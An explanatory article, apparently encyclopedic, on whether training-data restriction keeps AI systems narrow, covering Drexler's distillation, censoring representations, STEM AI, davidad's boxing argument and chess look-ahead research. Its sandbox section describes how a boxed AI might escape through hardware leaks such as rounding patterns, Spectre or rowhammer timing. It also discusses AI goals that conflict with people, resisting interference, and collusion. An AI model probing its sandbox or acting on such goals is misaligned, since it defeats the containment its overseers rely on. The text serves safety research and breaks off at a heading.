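# Can restricted training data keep an AI narrow if its internal algorithms are general?

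## What the dispute is about

Data restriction means choosing or filtering an AI model's training data so that the model never learns certain fields or facts. In its mild form, a developer removes texts about a subject such as dangerous biology from the data of an otherwise ordinary language model. In its strong form, the developer trains the model on only one harmless subject. STEM AI, a proposal to train a powerful system only on abstract science and mathematics, is an example of the strong form. In both cases, the aim is a narrow system that is capable within its field and harmless outside it because it lacks knowledge.

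Narrow data can teach a model general methods. For example, a procedure for searching through options works on train timetables as well as on equations. Researchers therefore disagree about how much safety a gap in a model's knowledge can provide once the model's internal algorithms are general.

### A model that has seen only mathematics

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model only on a number puzzle called Countdown, in which the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides four numbers to reach a target. Simple hand-written programs produced 500,000 records of attempts, with every wrong turn written out as text. Only about 57% of the attempts succeeded. The model learned to predict these records one token (a word, a symbol or a piece of one) at a time. It learned to try a path, abandon it and return to an earlier point, and it solved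 51.27% of puzzles with new numbers. An otherwise identical model trained on 500,000 correct solutions, without the wrong turns, solved 25.73%.

An experiment in algebra shows the other ability at issue, generalising. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on multiplication facts from finite groups. A group is a set of elements with a multiplication that obeys a few fixed laws. The facts were written in letters whose meaning changed from one training sequence to the next, so memorising what a letter stood for was useless, and the model had to infer it from the facts in its input. For example, if an earlier fact reads dc = c, then d is the identity element (the one that changes nothing), and dp must equal p. The trained model was almost always right on groups of eight elements that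 the training data had left out. It still did well on semigroups, which drop some of the laws, but its accuracy collapsed on magmas, which drop all of them.

Suppose a much larger model had both abilities and had read all of mathematics and nothing else. It could search for a proof and learn an unfamiliar structure from a page of examples, but it would have no facts about people, computers or money. The dispute is over whether this model could do harm outside mathematics, and what someone would have to add before it could. The premise itself needs evidence, because Gandhi and colleagues tested only Countdown and name the transfer of search between domains as an open question.

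### A general way of learning, and a general model

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, changes each weight (an adjustable number in the network) slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. The method is general in the sense that much the same code will train a transformer on chess moves, DNA or English.

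The resulting model is not necessarily general. Todd and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work in which transformers learned arithmetic on symbols with fixed meanings. Those networks learned a specialised method that represents numbers as waves (a Fourier basis). When the symbols have no fixed meaning, the same kind of training instead produces rules about identity and cancellation, so the difference came from the data.

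A narrow training task does not guarantee a narrow model either. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model usually has one task, predicting the next token. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls it misleading to label language models narrow for this reason, because predicting text well takes so many different capabilities. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. After fine-tuning in the Countdown experiment, the model solved about 36% of a sample of puzzles that the hand-written programs had failed to solve when they produced its training data. It also solved about 4% of a harder sample that none of those programs could solve.

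In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes a related distinction between learning and competence. People call a child intelligent for how well it learns and an expert intelligent for what she can do. In AI engineering, the two can be separated, because a released system can be fixed software that performs tasks without learning. Drexler also argues that a system can have broad knowledge and still have a tightly bounded task, such as translation.

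| | Broad knowledge | Narrow knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **General algorithms** | A general-purpose language model | The algebra model of Todd and colleagues |
| **Special algorithms** | A dedicated translation system of the kind Drexler discusses | An arithmetic network that relies on the Fourier trick |

The translation system fits its cell only loosely, because a system with a narrow task may still use general algorithms internally. The dispute is about the top-right cell.

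### Search, induction and in-context learning

Search means trying candidate steps towards a goal, checking where they lead, and backing up when they fail. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a Countdown case with the target 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5. With one further dead end left out, it runs:

```
2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10. These give 13 or 7: go back.
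2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5. These give 10: stop.
```

Induction means reading a general rule off particular cases and applying it to a new one:

```
3, 6, 12, 24
Each number doubles the one before, so the next is 48.
```

Induction can give wrong answers. For example, one component of the algebra model answers "ab" with the value given earlier for "ba", which is correct in many groups but not all. The component promoted the symbol it had looked up more than 97% of the time, even when that symbol was wrong.

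In-context learning means picking up a task or fact from the model's input, with no change to its weights. *Learning to grok* (2024) studies it with number pairs (x, y) and a label for each pair. The label is ax + by, or rather the remainder after division by 29, and the input never states a and b. With a = 2 and b = 3 the model might see:

```
(1, 0) → 2     (0, 1) → 3     (1, 1) → 5
(4, 5) → ?     The answer is 23.
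```

This is induction at the time of use. In-context learning also covers the simpler case where the input states a fact and the model uses it. Both cases make Drexler's distinction a little less clear, because a model with frozen weights can still learn something for as long as the input lasts.

Search can be specialized or general. A chess network that looks ahead is searching, but only for good chess moves. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth, calls a search process general-purpose if it takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Such a process is retargetable, meaning that the same procedure can plan for a new goal. For example, A*, a classic path-finding algorithm, accepts any start and end point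 on a map. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it works on smaller problems of the same form, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento.

He expects training to produce this kind of search because one procedure that can call itself takes up less of a network than many separate ones. His argument depends on a training environment with a wide variety of problems, which restricted data may not provide. Ivan Vendrov, replying to the post, disputed that training favours compact procedures for their own sake, although the post made him more inclined to expect something like A* inside trained networks.

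According to the same post, efficient search needs world knowledge because it relies on heuristics, rough guides to which options deserve attention. johnswentworth argues that heuristics usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone with a full diary who plans a grocery trip finds a free hour first and then picks the shop. That heuristic serves many goals, but only in a life with little free time. The programs that taught the Countdown model guided their search by how far the sum of the remaining numbers was from the target, which would not help in planning a burglary. There are general ways to make new heuristics. A planner can ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the answer as a guide to the original one. But it has to know the constraints first, and it lacks that knowledge in an unfamiliar environment.

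### The two claims

The missing-knowledge claim is that a model without world knowledge (facts about people, technology, institutions and the physical world) cannot do harm outside its training field, however general its algorithms are.

Drexler argues that information absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will also be absent from its outputs, so the system cannot perform a task that requires it. Inference can extend what a system knows, but only within limits. Nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* adds that chess has misled people about this. Chess has simple rules and hides nothing from the players, so better algorithms and more computing power always help, whereas translating a document or running an organisation depends on knowledge.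 *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) more cautiously treats a limited dataset as one way to keep an agent narrow. It holds that people might operate such an agent safely if its limits make the risk of losing control small enough, but it does not expect the risk to vanish, and it warns that narrow systems could collude.

The missing-knowledge claim applies only outside a model's training field. If a mathematics model found a fast way to factor large numbers, somebody could use the result to break much of the world's encryption. The model would need no world knowledge to find the method, so lacking that knowledge would not prevent the harm.

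The cheap-supply claim is that someone can supply the missing knowledge for a small fraction of the original training cost, so restricting the training data does little to limit what the model can become. The claim rests on a view about which part of intelligence is hard to build. *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment* presents an extreme version, in which general intelligence is a planning algorithm that a system either has or lacks, and new knowledge is of no practical use to a system without it. If that is right, a mathematics model that already has the algorithm lacks only the facts. The opposite view is that competence, in people as much as in machines, is mostly knowledge and practice in a particular field. Someone who wanted to make the mathematics model dangerous would then have to carry out much of the training that the restriction had left out.

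Both claims can be true because they cover different cases. Drexler's premise is about information absent both in training and in use, while the claim that missing information is easy to supply is about information that appears in use or in a later round of training. A person can accept that a model that lacks the information is harmless and still doubt that it will go without it for long.

### How knowledge gets in, and what it costs

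Knowledge can reach a restricted model through its input, through fine-tuning, or through inference from traces left in the data.

The input is the easiest route to use. A user can paste in a textbook chapter, or a search tool can find documents and add them to the input, which is called retrieval. To learn from this material, the model needs in-context learning and a vocabulary that can express it. The algebra model's vocabulary consists of sixteen symbols, an equals sign and a comma, so nobody can teach it chemistry through its input. A language model whose developer filtered biology out of the training data can still take a biology paper as input, though how much the paper would help it is a separate question.

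Fine-tuning requires suitable data and some access to the weights. Open-weight models are the most exposed because anyone can download their weights. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data shows promise for making these models more resistant to harmful tampering. This counts against the claim that missing knowledge is easy to add later, in at least some settings.

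Filters miss some of the material they are meant to remove. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes how difficult it is to remove every instance of harmful material from datasets as large as those behind leading models. Even a perfect filter would leave indirect evidence. Computer code with no prose in it still contains variable names, dates and error messages, from which a model that is good at induction may piece together some of what the filter took out.

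Recovery can be measured by the number of tokens, training steps or units of compute a restricted model needs to match a control model of the same design trained on unrestricted data. If the control took *C* units of training and the restricted model matches its score after *c* further units, the claim that missing knowledge is easy to supply means that *c*/*C* is small. For example, if the control trained on a trillion tokens and the restricted model caught up after ten billion more, the ratio would be 1%. The ratio depends on the test, since a model may match the control on multiple-choice questions long before it matches it at planning an experiment. It also depends on how the knowledge is supplied, because fine-tuning is done once, while knowledge in the input takes up tokens at every use.

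If broadening a narrow model costs one per cent of a hundred-million-dollar training run, the bill is a million dollars, enough to deter most people who want to misuse a model on their own. The developer could easily afford that and has a commercial motive to spend it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that limiting a model's capabilities can hinder commercial objectives, and gives the example of coding, which customers value but attackers can also use. If the model can call a search engine, it may need only a few queries to find what its training data left out. Money is then no longer the obstacle, and the safeguard is whatever controls the model's access to the search engine.

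### Misuse, and goals of the model's own

In misuse, a person supplies the goal and most of the world knowledge. A would-be poisoner already knows about shops, doors and the police. He wants one body of expertise from the model, so the restriction has to keep that expertise out even when he tries to restore it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes emerging evidence that removing data may work better against complex harms, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. One plausible reason is that a complex harm requires many connected facts, and a misuser cannot easily restore them all.

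A model that pursues its own goals, by contrast, may have no human accomplice to fill the gaps in its knowledge. The model in the mathematics example lacks even the information that it is a program on a computer, that people can switch it off, and how those people behave. The missing-knowledge claim is most plausible in this case. But these are ordinary facts, which a filter for dangerous content would leave in the training data. Only the strong form of data restriction removes them, and a developer who trains the mathematics model to explain its proofs to people begins to put them back.

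## Proposals to give a general reasoner only harmless knowledge

Since 2015, AI safety researchers have suggested several ways to keep a general reasoner harmless by controlling what it knows. Eric Drexler proposed removing a learner's knowledge and then limiting what it is given back. Participants in a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, devised a way to erase unwanted knowledge during training. In 2020 Evan Hubinger described STEM AI, a system trained only on science, engineering and mathematics problems. In 2022 David A. Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, argued that a developer can stop a system from learning any particular fact about our world, however intelligent the system is.

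*Position* (2026) divides methods for controlling AI capabilities into data-based methods, which shape the training data; learning-based methods, which change a model's weights during training; and system-based methods, such as filters and monitors around the finished model. The proposals draw on all three, and their claimed benefits vary considerably.

### Drexler's distilled learner

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) imagines a hard case in which AI systems can already improve other AI systems rapidly, nobody understands what is inside them, competition ensures that people will use them, and researchers have no full solution for controlling them. He assumes that the ability to improve AI comes before dangerous agency, or that developers can return to a saved earlier version and develop it again under better control. Otherwise, the developers might be working with a system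 that was trying to defeat their methods.

In this situation a developer can have one AI system rewrite another, and can choose what counts as an improvement. Drexler treats the rewriting as an operation with three inputs: the system that does the work, the system it rewrites, and the measure of success. In simplified form:

```
Improve(base AI, object AI, smarter)        gives a smarter AI
Improve(initial AI, initial AI, smallest)   gives a distilled AI
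```

Minimum description length (MDL) is roughly the size of the shortest description from which someone could rebuild a thing. The distilled AI is the smallest system the initial AI can construct that still passes a broad set of tests, and it is allowed to study a suitable curriculum before each test. Suppose a system consists of 10 megabytes of learning procedures and 10 gigabytes of facts. The curriculum supplies the facts, so a version without them passes the same tests at about a thousandth of the size.

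Drexler's main example of knowledge that distillation removes is vocabulary, which is bulky and easy to teach. A distilled system cannot recover it by reasoning, because it cannot deduce whether the people outside speak English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec (an extinct Mayan language). It also cannot deduce the historical facts that fill most academic fields, or the parts of chemistry that depend on physical constants such as the mass of the electron. He thinks the knowledge the learner must keep falls within the formal sciences, such as mathematics, logic and statistics. He points to infants as evidence that a general learner can start without the words or grammar of any particular language.

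Distillation should remove plans as well as facts, because a specific plan for acting in the outside world contains a lot of information that a general learner does not need. A hostile system might build such a plan into the structures it uses for learning, where nobody would recognise it. Drexler replies that distillation would replace those structures with new, compact ones that do the same job, so nobody would have to understand the old ones to discard them.

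The developer then teaches each copy of the learner a separate, audited course. Drexler calls this control of inputs knowledge metering. One copy might become a theorem prover and another a designer of hypersonic aircraft, and neither course would cover politics. Tasks also carry information, so the developer can start each one from the same saved state, and the system keeps nothing from earlier tasks.

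A learner of this kind would probably be very easy to broaden. The tests select for a system that can learn whole subjects from a curriculum, so anyone who obtained the learner would need only a curriculum for the missing subjects. Drexler's partial remedy is a second distillation after the course, which can remove the ability to learn and leave a fixed specialist. This specialist is safer than the missing-knowledge claim requires, because it lacks the general algorithm as well as the knowledge. The distilled learner it came from would still need to be secured, since it could still be taught the missing subjects.

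Narrow specialists have limited uses, and Drexler wants to combine them. His example is an engineering system in which one component talks and sketches with the user, another turns the conversation into a physical specification, and others generate, test and catalogue designs. The catalogue lets the system accumulate designs without other knowledge. But he warns that these techniques alone "cannot ensure safety", because someone could combine specialists into a system with no effective constraints on its abilities. He also notes that circuit design and strategic planning lie on one continuum of reasoning from ends to means. According to *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, he and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano both think there are ways to prevent deceptive collusion among several such systems.

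The other gap Drexler admits is that a system might infer knowledge it wasn't given. He thinks the limits on what it can infer will sometimes be clear, but may be extraordinarily hard to judge when it is given samples of informal knowledge about the world. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which published his report, described the range of safe applications as an open question.

### Erasing what a network knows outside its task

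The MIRI workshop's *Censoring out-of-domain representations* proposes selectively removing knowledge while a network trains. The paper addresses the problem that a general reasoner with a task in one domain may find a solution outside it. For example, a system that tunes a newsfeed might learn to play on its readers' fears. It might also tamper with its own sensors instead of changing what they measure, which researchers call wireheading. To forbid such actions directly, the developer would have to define the domain exactly. The workshop instead proposes keeping the network from knowing too much outside the domain.

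A network turns its input into internal representations, which are lists of numbers that its later layers use. The developer adds a second network, a censor, and trains it to predict unwanted information from these numbers, such as what a person will say next in a conversation. Normally, the training signal from the censor's predictions would change the main network to make those predictions more accurate. The developer reverses the sign of that signal, so the main network changes to make them less accurate. Training on the main network's own task has the opposite effect wherever the information is useful for that task.

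Total erasure could ruin the network's performance. The proposal therefore erases only what exceeds the knowledge of some simple model that people already consider safe. One way to write the main network's objective is:

```
minimise   L_task + λ × max(0, L_base − L_censor)
```

Each L is a prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the erasure. If the safe model predicts human conversation with an error of 2.0 and the censor, by reading the main network, has an error of 1.5, the penalty is 0.5λ. When the censor's error rises to 2.0, the penalty is zero and the erasing stops. The censor trains throughout to lower its own error. Suggested applications include an AI that plays text adventure games with no better grasp of psychology than a basic language model has, and one that does chemistry in a sealed box with only a crude idea of what lies outside it.

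One commenter replied that the censor needs a very specific definition of what is outside the domain. Otherwise, training will find whichever solution works best in the domain without triggering that particular censor. Another agreed that the method could remove named pieces of knowledge but saw no good way to remove everything outside a domain; a list of forbidden knowledge always omits whatever nobody thought of.

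Another comment therefore proposes a list of permitted knowledge. The developer first builds a censor that would erase everything the system knows, for example by preventing it from predicting anything about its own input. The developer then censors the censor itself so that it cannot detect knowledge relevant to the permitted domain, which the system may then keep. This fails more safely than a list of forbidden knowledge, because any subject the developer forgets to list is erased. But the developer still has to define the permitted domain with example data, which may imply a wider or narrower domain than intended. Chemistry papers, for instance, cover reactions, but also how chemists write, argue and apply for funding.

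The commenter suggests testing the censor on translation. Google had trained systems on some pairs of languages and found that they could also translate between pairs they had not been trained on. Researchers could train a system to translate between A and B and between B and C, use the censor to suppress translation from A to C, and check whether translation from C to A disappeared too. The original proposal was presented as needing more development before anyone could tell whether it would do something interesting. One discussant thought it would not withstand extremely capable systems, because it only makes learning about the outside less attractive.

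### STEM AI

Hubinger proposes training a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and using transparency tools (methods for inspecting what a network computes) to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. The main aim is to keep the model from understanding people, because a model with no knowledge of human beliefs and habits should have trouble deceiving anyone.

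Kumar and Garrabrant made the case for avoiding models of people in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*. They observed that human values are hard to specify, so much safety research has AI systems learn about them from what people say and do. They urged researchers to put more effort into designs that work without models of people. A system that has never learned much about people is further from being able to manipulate them. The main counterargument is that developers would have to give up some kinds of human supervision, because a system that learns to satisfy people who inspect its reasoning will learn about those people.

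Hubinger thinks that even with this restriction, the best possible STEM AI, in the limit of training, would probably have goals that put it in conflict with people, because many different aims give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid interference. He hopes the conflict never arises, because the model never reasons about anything outside its sandbox, the closed environment in which it works. But he notes that the model could reason only about permitted subjects and still create another model that reasons about forbidden ones.

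He suggests that developers either try to prevent the model from containing any internal search towards goals, or allow such a search only if it is myopic, meaning that it considers the present answer and ignores later consequences. Both remedies depend on transparency tools that can check whether a network meets the condition. He thinks leaving people out of the data may also help, because a network that models an agent is more likely to become one.

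Hubinger is ambivalent about how useful STEM AI would be. Advances in protein folding and nanotechnology could bring enormous economic benefits and help cure major illnesses. But of the eleven proposals he compares, STEM AI is the only one that cannot be used for research on aligning AI systems with people, because that research requires thinking about people. It could even leave the world worse off if its discoveries made powerful AI easier to build but not easier to align. In a later discussion, a sceptic objected that nobody had a plausible plan for using a STEM AI to deal with the unrestricted system that someone else would build the following year.

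### davidad's argument from a different universe

Security engineers generally assume that computers leak information through side channels, such as the heat, sound and radio waves that a running processor gives off. A patient observer can learn from these what the processor is computing. davidad accepts that developers cannot fully stop information from leaking out of a computation, but he claims they can stop it from leaking in.

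The argument begins with a mathematical function, which assigns a fixed output to each input. The square of 7 is 49 on any computer, even one in another universe. A deterministic training run, which always produces the same result from the same input, is also a function, though a far more complicated one. Its result cannot depend on the room, the date or the people who started it unless the input contains information about them. A mind that existed only inside this calculation would have no access to physics and could learn about the outside only from its input.

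The remaining question is how much the input reveals. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this exact. Let *x* be the training data, and suppose the system is comparing our universe with some other one:

```
P(ours | x)       P(ours)       P(x | ours)
------------  =  ---------  ×  ------------
P(other | x)      P(other)      P(x | other)
```

The fraction on the far right measures how strongly the data favour our universe. Suppose photographs of door handles have a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing in data from our universe, and a one-in-a-billion chance in data from a universe without hands. Such a photograph multiplies the odds in favour of our universe by a million. If the data are equally likely in both universes, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Better reasoning cannot help, because even the best possible reasoner would multiply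 by 1.

davidad sets two conditions:

1. The training data must be just as likely in, for example, a universe where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon built the AI and atoms obey the Bohr model, an early theory in which electrons circle the nucleus on fixed orbits.
2. The computation must run in a simple sandbox with no clock, no network connection and no source of randomness, on memory that corrects its own errors.

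If both hold, he argues, a system built for a particular task cannot learn any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry.

His model case is Go self-play, in which a program learns the board game using only the rules and the games it plays against itself. The rules carry a little information, since someone chose Go and a board of a certain size, but none about viruses or how to flatter a laboratory technician. He adds that this example may have partly shaped people's intuitions about AI safety. A Go program can become arbitrarily strong without endangering anybody, and people then expect the same of systems whose training data are nothing like Go.

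The other example is a simulator of Newtonian physics with semi-rigid objects of random shapes. A system trained on it might learn some mechanics useful in engineering, and davidad acknowledges that it carries more risk than Go. Newton's laws describe large objects well in our universe and might also do so in one with different atoms, so they reveal little about ours. Random shapes also limit what the system can learn about people, whereas a simulator full of chairs, stairs and keyboards would reveal how tall its makers are and how many fingers they have. The ban on randomness still allows random shapes, because a program can generate the same ones every time from a fixed starting number.

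davidad does not think that developers meet either condition by default, and he names widely used collections of web pages, text and videos as data that fail the first. *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* goes further than he does. It puts the probability that an AI learns virology from data without virology at zero, and claims that the precautions cost no performance. The argument for zero is that whatever still leaks in after a developer has removed the clocks and networks consists of random hardware errors, and nobody can learn anything from pure noise.

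### Bits that leak through the hardware

Several readers doubted that a computer could behave like a pure function. Computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can affect the result. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4   =   100 + 0.4   =   100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)   =   100 + 0.8   =   101
```

A program that gets 101 can infer that the machine added the small numbers first. Real processors split a long sum among several cores, and the rounding errors show how they split it. One commenter argued that an AI could collect enough such clues to identify the type of processor, and might then guess which software weaknesses to attack.

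davidad answered that binary numbers, and the common way of storing very large and very small ones, are natural choices that other civilisations would probably make too. He discussed subnormal numbers, a special format for values extremely close to zero, and expected at least 10% of alien computers to have them. On that estimate, seeing the format tells the system at most about 3.3 bits, since log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3. He agreed that developers should filter out one more arbitrary detail, the codes that some processors attach to invalid results. The commenter replied that every design decision contributes a few more bits and that nobody knows how many an attack would need. If all civilisations use nearly the same computers, the system needs few clues to attack one, and if their computers differ widely, each clue is worth more.

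But facts about number formats contain no virology, so the leak weakens davidad's argument mainly if the system can use it to open a wider channel. In *All of β-redex's Comments + Replies*, β-redex pointed to Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let a program inside a sandbox infer data from outside it. davidad replied that such attacks need a clock, or something else whose output varies between runs, and that his second condition removes these. He noted that blockchain programs already run deterministically, because thousands of computers must agree on the result.

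β-redex was not convinced that anyone could remove every clock. In an attack known as rowhammer, a program writes to one part of the memory so often that bits in a neighbouring part flip. How many writes this takes depends on how fast they come, so a program could perhaps use the flips as a crude timer, and with a timer the Spectre attacks become possible again. β-redex did not claim that this particular attack would work, only that nobody has shown that nothing like it could.

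Ordinary hardware faults matter much less. davidad cites a rate of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters, and puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at one to three million device-hours. That implies between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults for the whole run. A run a hundred times as long would have at most about six, and these would be close to random. The argument from noise in *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* works for such faults, but it does not cover rowhammer, where the program causes the errors itself and their timing carries information.

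On balance, the hardware objections mean that the probability of escape is very small rather than zero. They concern an AI that is looking for a way out of its sandbox, and a system that has learned only Go has had no reason to look. They matter more to a developer who trains a powerful general reasoner and wants a guarantee, and davidad himself treats the safeguards as engineering that will never be completely free of faults.

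### What the condition leaves room for

The condition on the data is much more limiting. In an exchange about whether the precautions reduce performance, a commenter considered what an AI would have to know to make computer processors faster. It would need detailed knowledge of present factories and available tools, sample programs, a description of what a working processor must do, and preferably conversations with engineers about the trade-offs. A fully general system would also be expected to design the new factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Hardly any of this would look the same in a universe with different atoms and minds. The commenter thought that at best a few extremely narrow parts of the work, such as certain optimisation problems, would meet the condition.

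The commenter was answering someone who hoped that an AI could safely know about technology and perhaps the economy, as long as it knew nothing about politics and social life. The commenter replied that an economy is full of facts about its members. For example, people who lived under water would have a different clothing industry, and people with a different theory of the atom would have a different chemical industry. The other person conceded that losing performance might be a serious problem and asked for experiments on how much a boxed system could still do.

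STEM AI has the same difficulty. Protein folding, one of Hubinger's examples of profitable work, depends on real atoms, and the proteins that laboratories have measured come from real organisms, including viruses that infect people. A developer probably can't get the benefits Hubinger describes while fully meeting davidad's condition.

Peter Barnett, an AI safety researcher, doubts that even the mathematics people have written down is free of information about the world. Textbooks use examples and analogies from ordinary life. An exercise about a mortgage, for instance, shows that people borrow money, own houses and pay by the month. Even without such exercises, a system could infer something about the readers from the choice of topics and the order of the explanations. Barnett accepts that a system trained only on mathematics, with the obvious references to the world removed, would probably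 be more limited than an ordinary one, but he is unsure how much useful work it could do.

Barnett also argues that excluding facts about people from the data is not enough if the training signal supplies them. If people score a research system's results by how useful they find them, the scores carry information about those people. To predict good scores, the system has to learn what its judges want, whether they find a text clear, and how the result fits into the rest of their project.

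The commenter whom Barnett had answered replied that training in a closed field gives a system no reason to think about anything else. A chess program that spent some of its capacity on the outside world would have less left for chess and would play worse, so training would remove the habit. This argument is plausible for chess and for formal proofs, where a computer can check each step without a human judge. It is less plausible for textbooks, because knowing about mortgages helps a model predict the next sentence of a mortgage exercise. Whether mathematics meets davidad's condition therefore depends on whether the system learns from bare formulas that a program generated or from books that people wrote.

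Restricting a system to harmless knowledge is harder in most of science than in mathematics. Another participant in the exchange, discussing the design of a rocket with a fusion engine, asked how a system would avoid a design that fails because the metal is weak at some point. It would need to know about the metal and the factory. Developers can define a correct proof without referring to the world, but they can define a cure for cancer only by what happens to the patient.

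*Boxing might work but we wont use it* (2023) gives up on restrictions of this kind on the grounds that developers will not bother with them. It raises no technical objection. It notes that OpenAI and Microsoft had just released a model with direct internet access, that free software let anyone easily connect a language model to outside tools, and that companies had trained their models on data that included machine learning papers and discussions of AI safety. Adoption also concerned davidad, who wrote his post partly to persuade people at AI companies to adopt at least one of his conditions.

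### Strict bounds and higher costs

Only davidad claims a strict bound. He argues that if the data are equally likely in another universe and the computation is deterministic, a system cannot learn facts about ours, however good it is at search or induction.

Part of the same argument applies to Drexler's methods, since no learner can work out a dictionary it has not been given. But once the learner has studied a course in aircraft design, the limit on its knowledge depends on what it can infer from the course, which Drexler says may be hard to judge. He claims that his proposal as a whole lowers the risk and widens the range of applications that people can recognise as safe.

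Of the other two proposals, erasing representations makes it harder for a network to acquire knowledge from outside the domain, and how much harder depends on how good the censor is. A STEM AI would have more difficulty deceiving people, but it would keep whatever traces of people its problems contain, and Hubinger relies on transparency tools to catch the rest. Neither proposal includes an estimate of how many tokens or training steps would restore what the system lacks.

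Even davidad's bound holds only until an input breaks his condition. Suppose a developer trains a general reasoner only on random shapes, then lets users type to it in English. The first message is already evidence that the system is in our universe rather than one of silicon octopuses, and a user could go on to give it the contents of a virology textbook. A Go program avoids this problem because it accepts only board positions. Drexler's specialists come close to this, because he gives them fixed interfaces that accept only mathematical expressions or engineering specifications. In both cases the protection lasts only as long as nobody changes the interface or retrains the system.

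## A chess network that looks ahead

davidad's example of a harmless system was a program that teaches itself Go. Researchers have looked inside a similar program for chess and found that its neural network had learned to look ahead. The network therefore has at least part of a general method and almost no world knowledge. This makes it the strongest case for the missing-knowledge claim, although other features of the network also help to keep it harmless.

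### The search that programmers wrote

AlphaZero, an AI program from DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it started from random play, knew only the rules, and defeated a world-champion program in each game. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that it needed about 44 million training games, played in roughly nine hours, to beat Stockfish, then the best chess program.

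AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network reads a position and produces a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is a forecast of the result. Around the network runs Monte Carlo tree search, ordinary code that explores one continuation after another. At each step, in simplified form, the search follows the move with the highest score:

```
score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)
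```

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, and P is the network's probability for it. The search has visited the move n times and the current position N times, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and N = 16. A move with P = 0.5, Q = 0.40 and 12 visits scores 0.40 + 2/13, or about 0.55. A move with P = 0.1, Q = 0.55 and 4 visits scores 0.55 + 0.4/5 = 0.63. The search follows the second move next, although the network gave the first a higher probability.

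The program plays the move with the most visits. Training then shifts the network's policy towards each move's share of the visits. If the search gave a knight move 70 of its 100 visits, the target probability for that move is 70%. Training also shifts the network's value estimate towards the final result of the game. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search produces better targets for the next round of training.

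The formula isn't specific to chess, so programmers can use the same code for Go if they supply different rules and train another network. They need another network because one that learned chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out. So in AlphaZero, the retargetable search that johnswentworth describes is in the code around the network. To find out whether the network has also learned to search, researchers switch off the tree search and have the network choose each move in a single pass.

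### What Jenner's team found inside Leela

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Its network is a transformer with 109 million weights that processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a token. Even without the program's usual tree search, the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

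This network learned by imitating records of searches that an earlier Leela network had guided, so it had to predict the result of a long search in one pass. It could do this by looking ahead or by storing a very large number of patterns. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the same training method for a newer version.

The team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook. The rook move is the third, counting each side's turn as one move. If Leela looks ahead, information about the third move should affect its choice of the first.

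The team tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle, then on a slightly altered board that changed the network's preferred move. Next they repeated the first run, but replaced the numbers computed for one square with those from the altered board. About two-thirds of the way through the network, replacing the numbers for the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Log odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so a fall of 1.88 takes a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential one in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which takes a probability of 50% to about 37%.

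Attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between squares, gave further evidence. One head often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. When the team set that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. Other heads follow the paths of knights, bishops or rooks. When the team stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.

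Finally, the team trained a probe, a small model that reads information from a network's internal numbers. The probe predicted with 92% accuracy where the third move would land. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on an untrained copy of Leela.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that reward look-ahead and traced a single line of play in each, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, or whether it compares alternative lines, as a search algorithm does.

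### Look-ahead or long patterns

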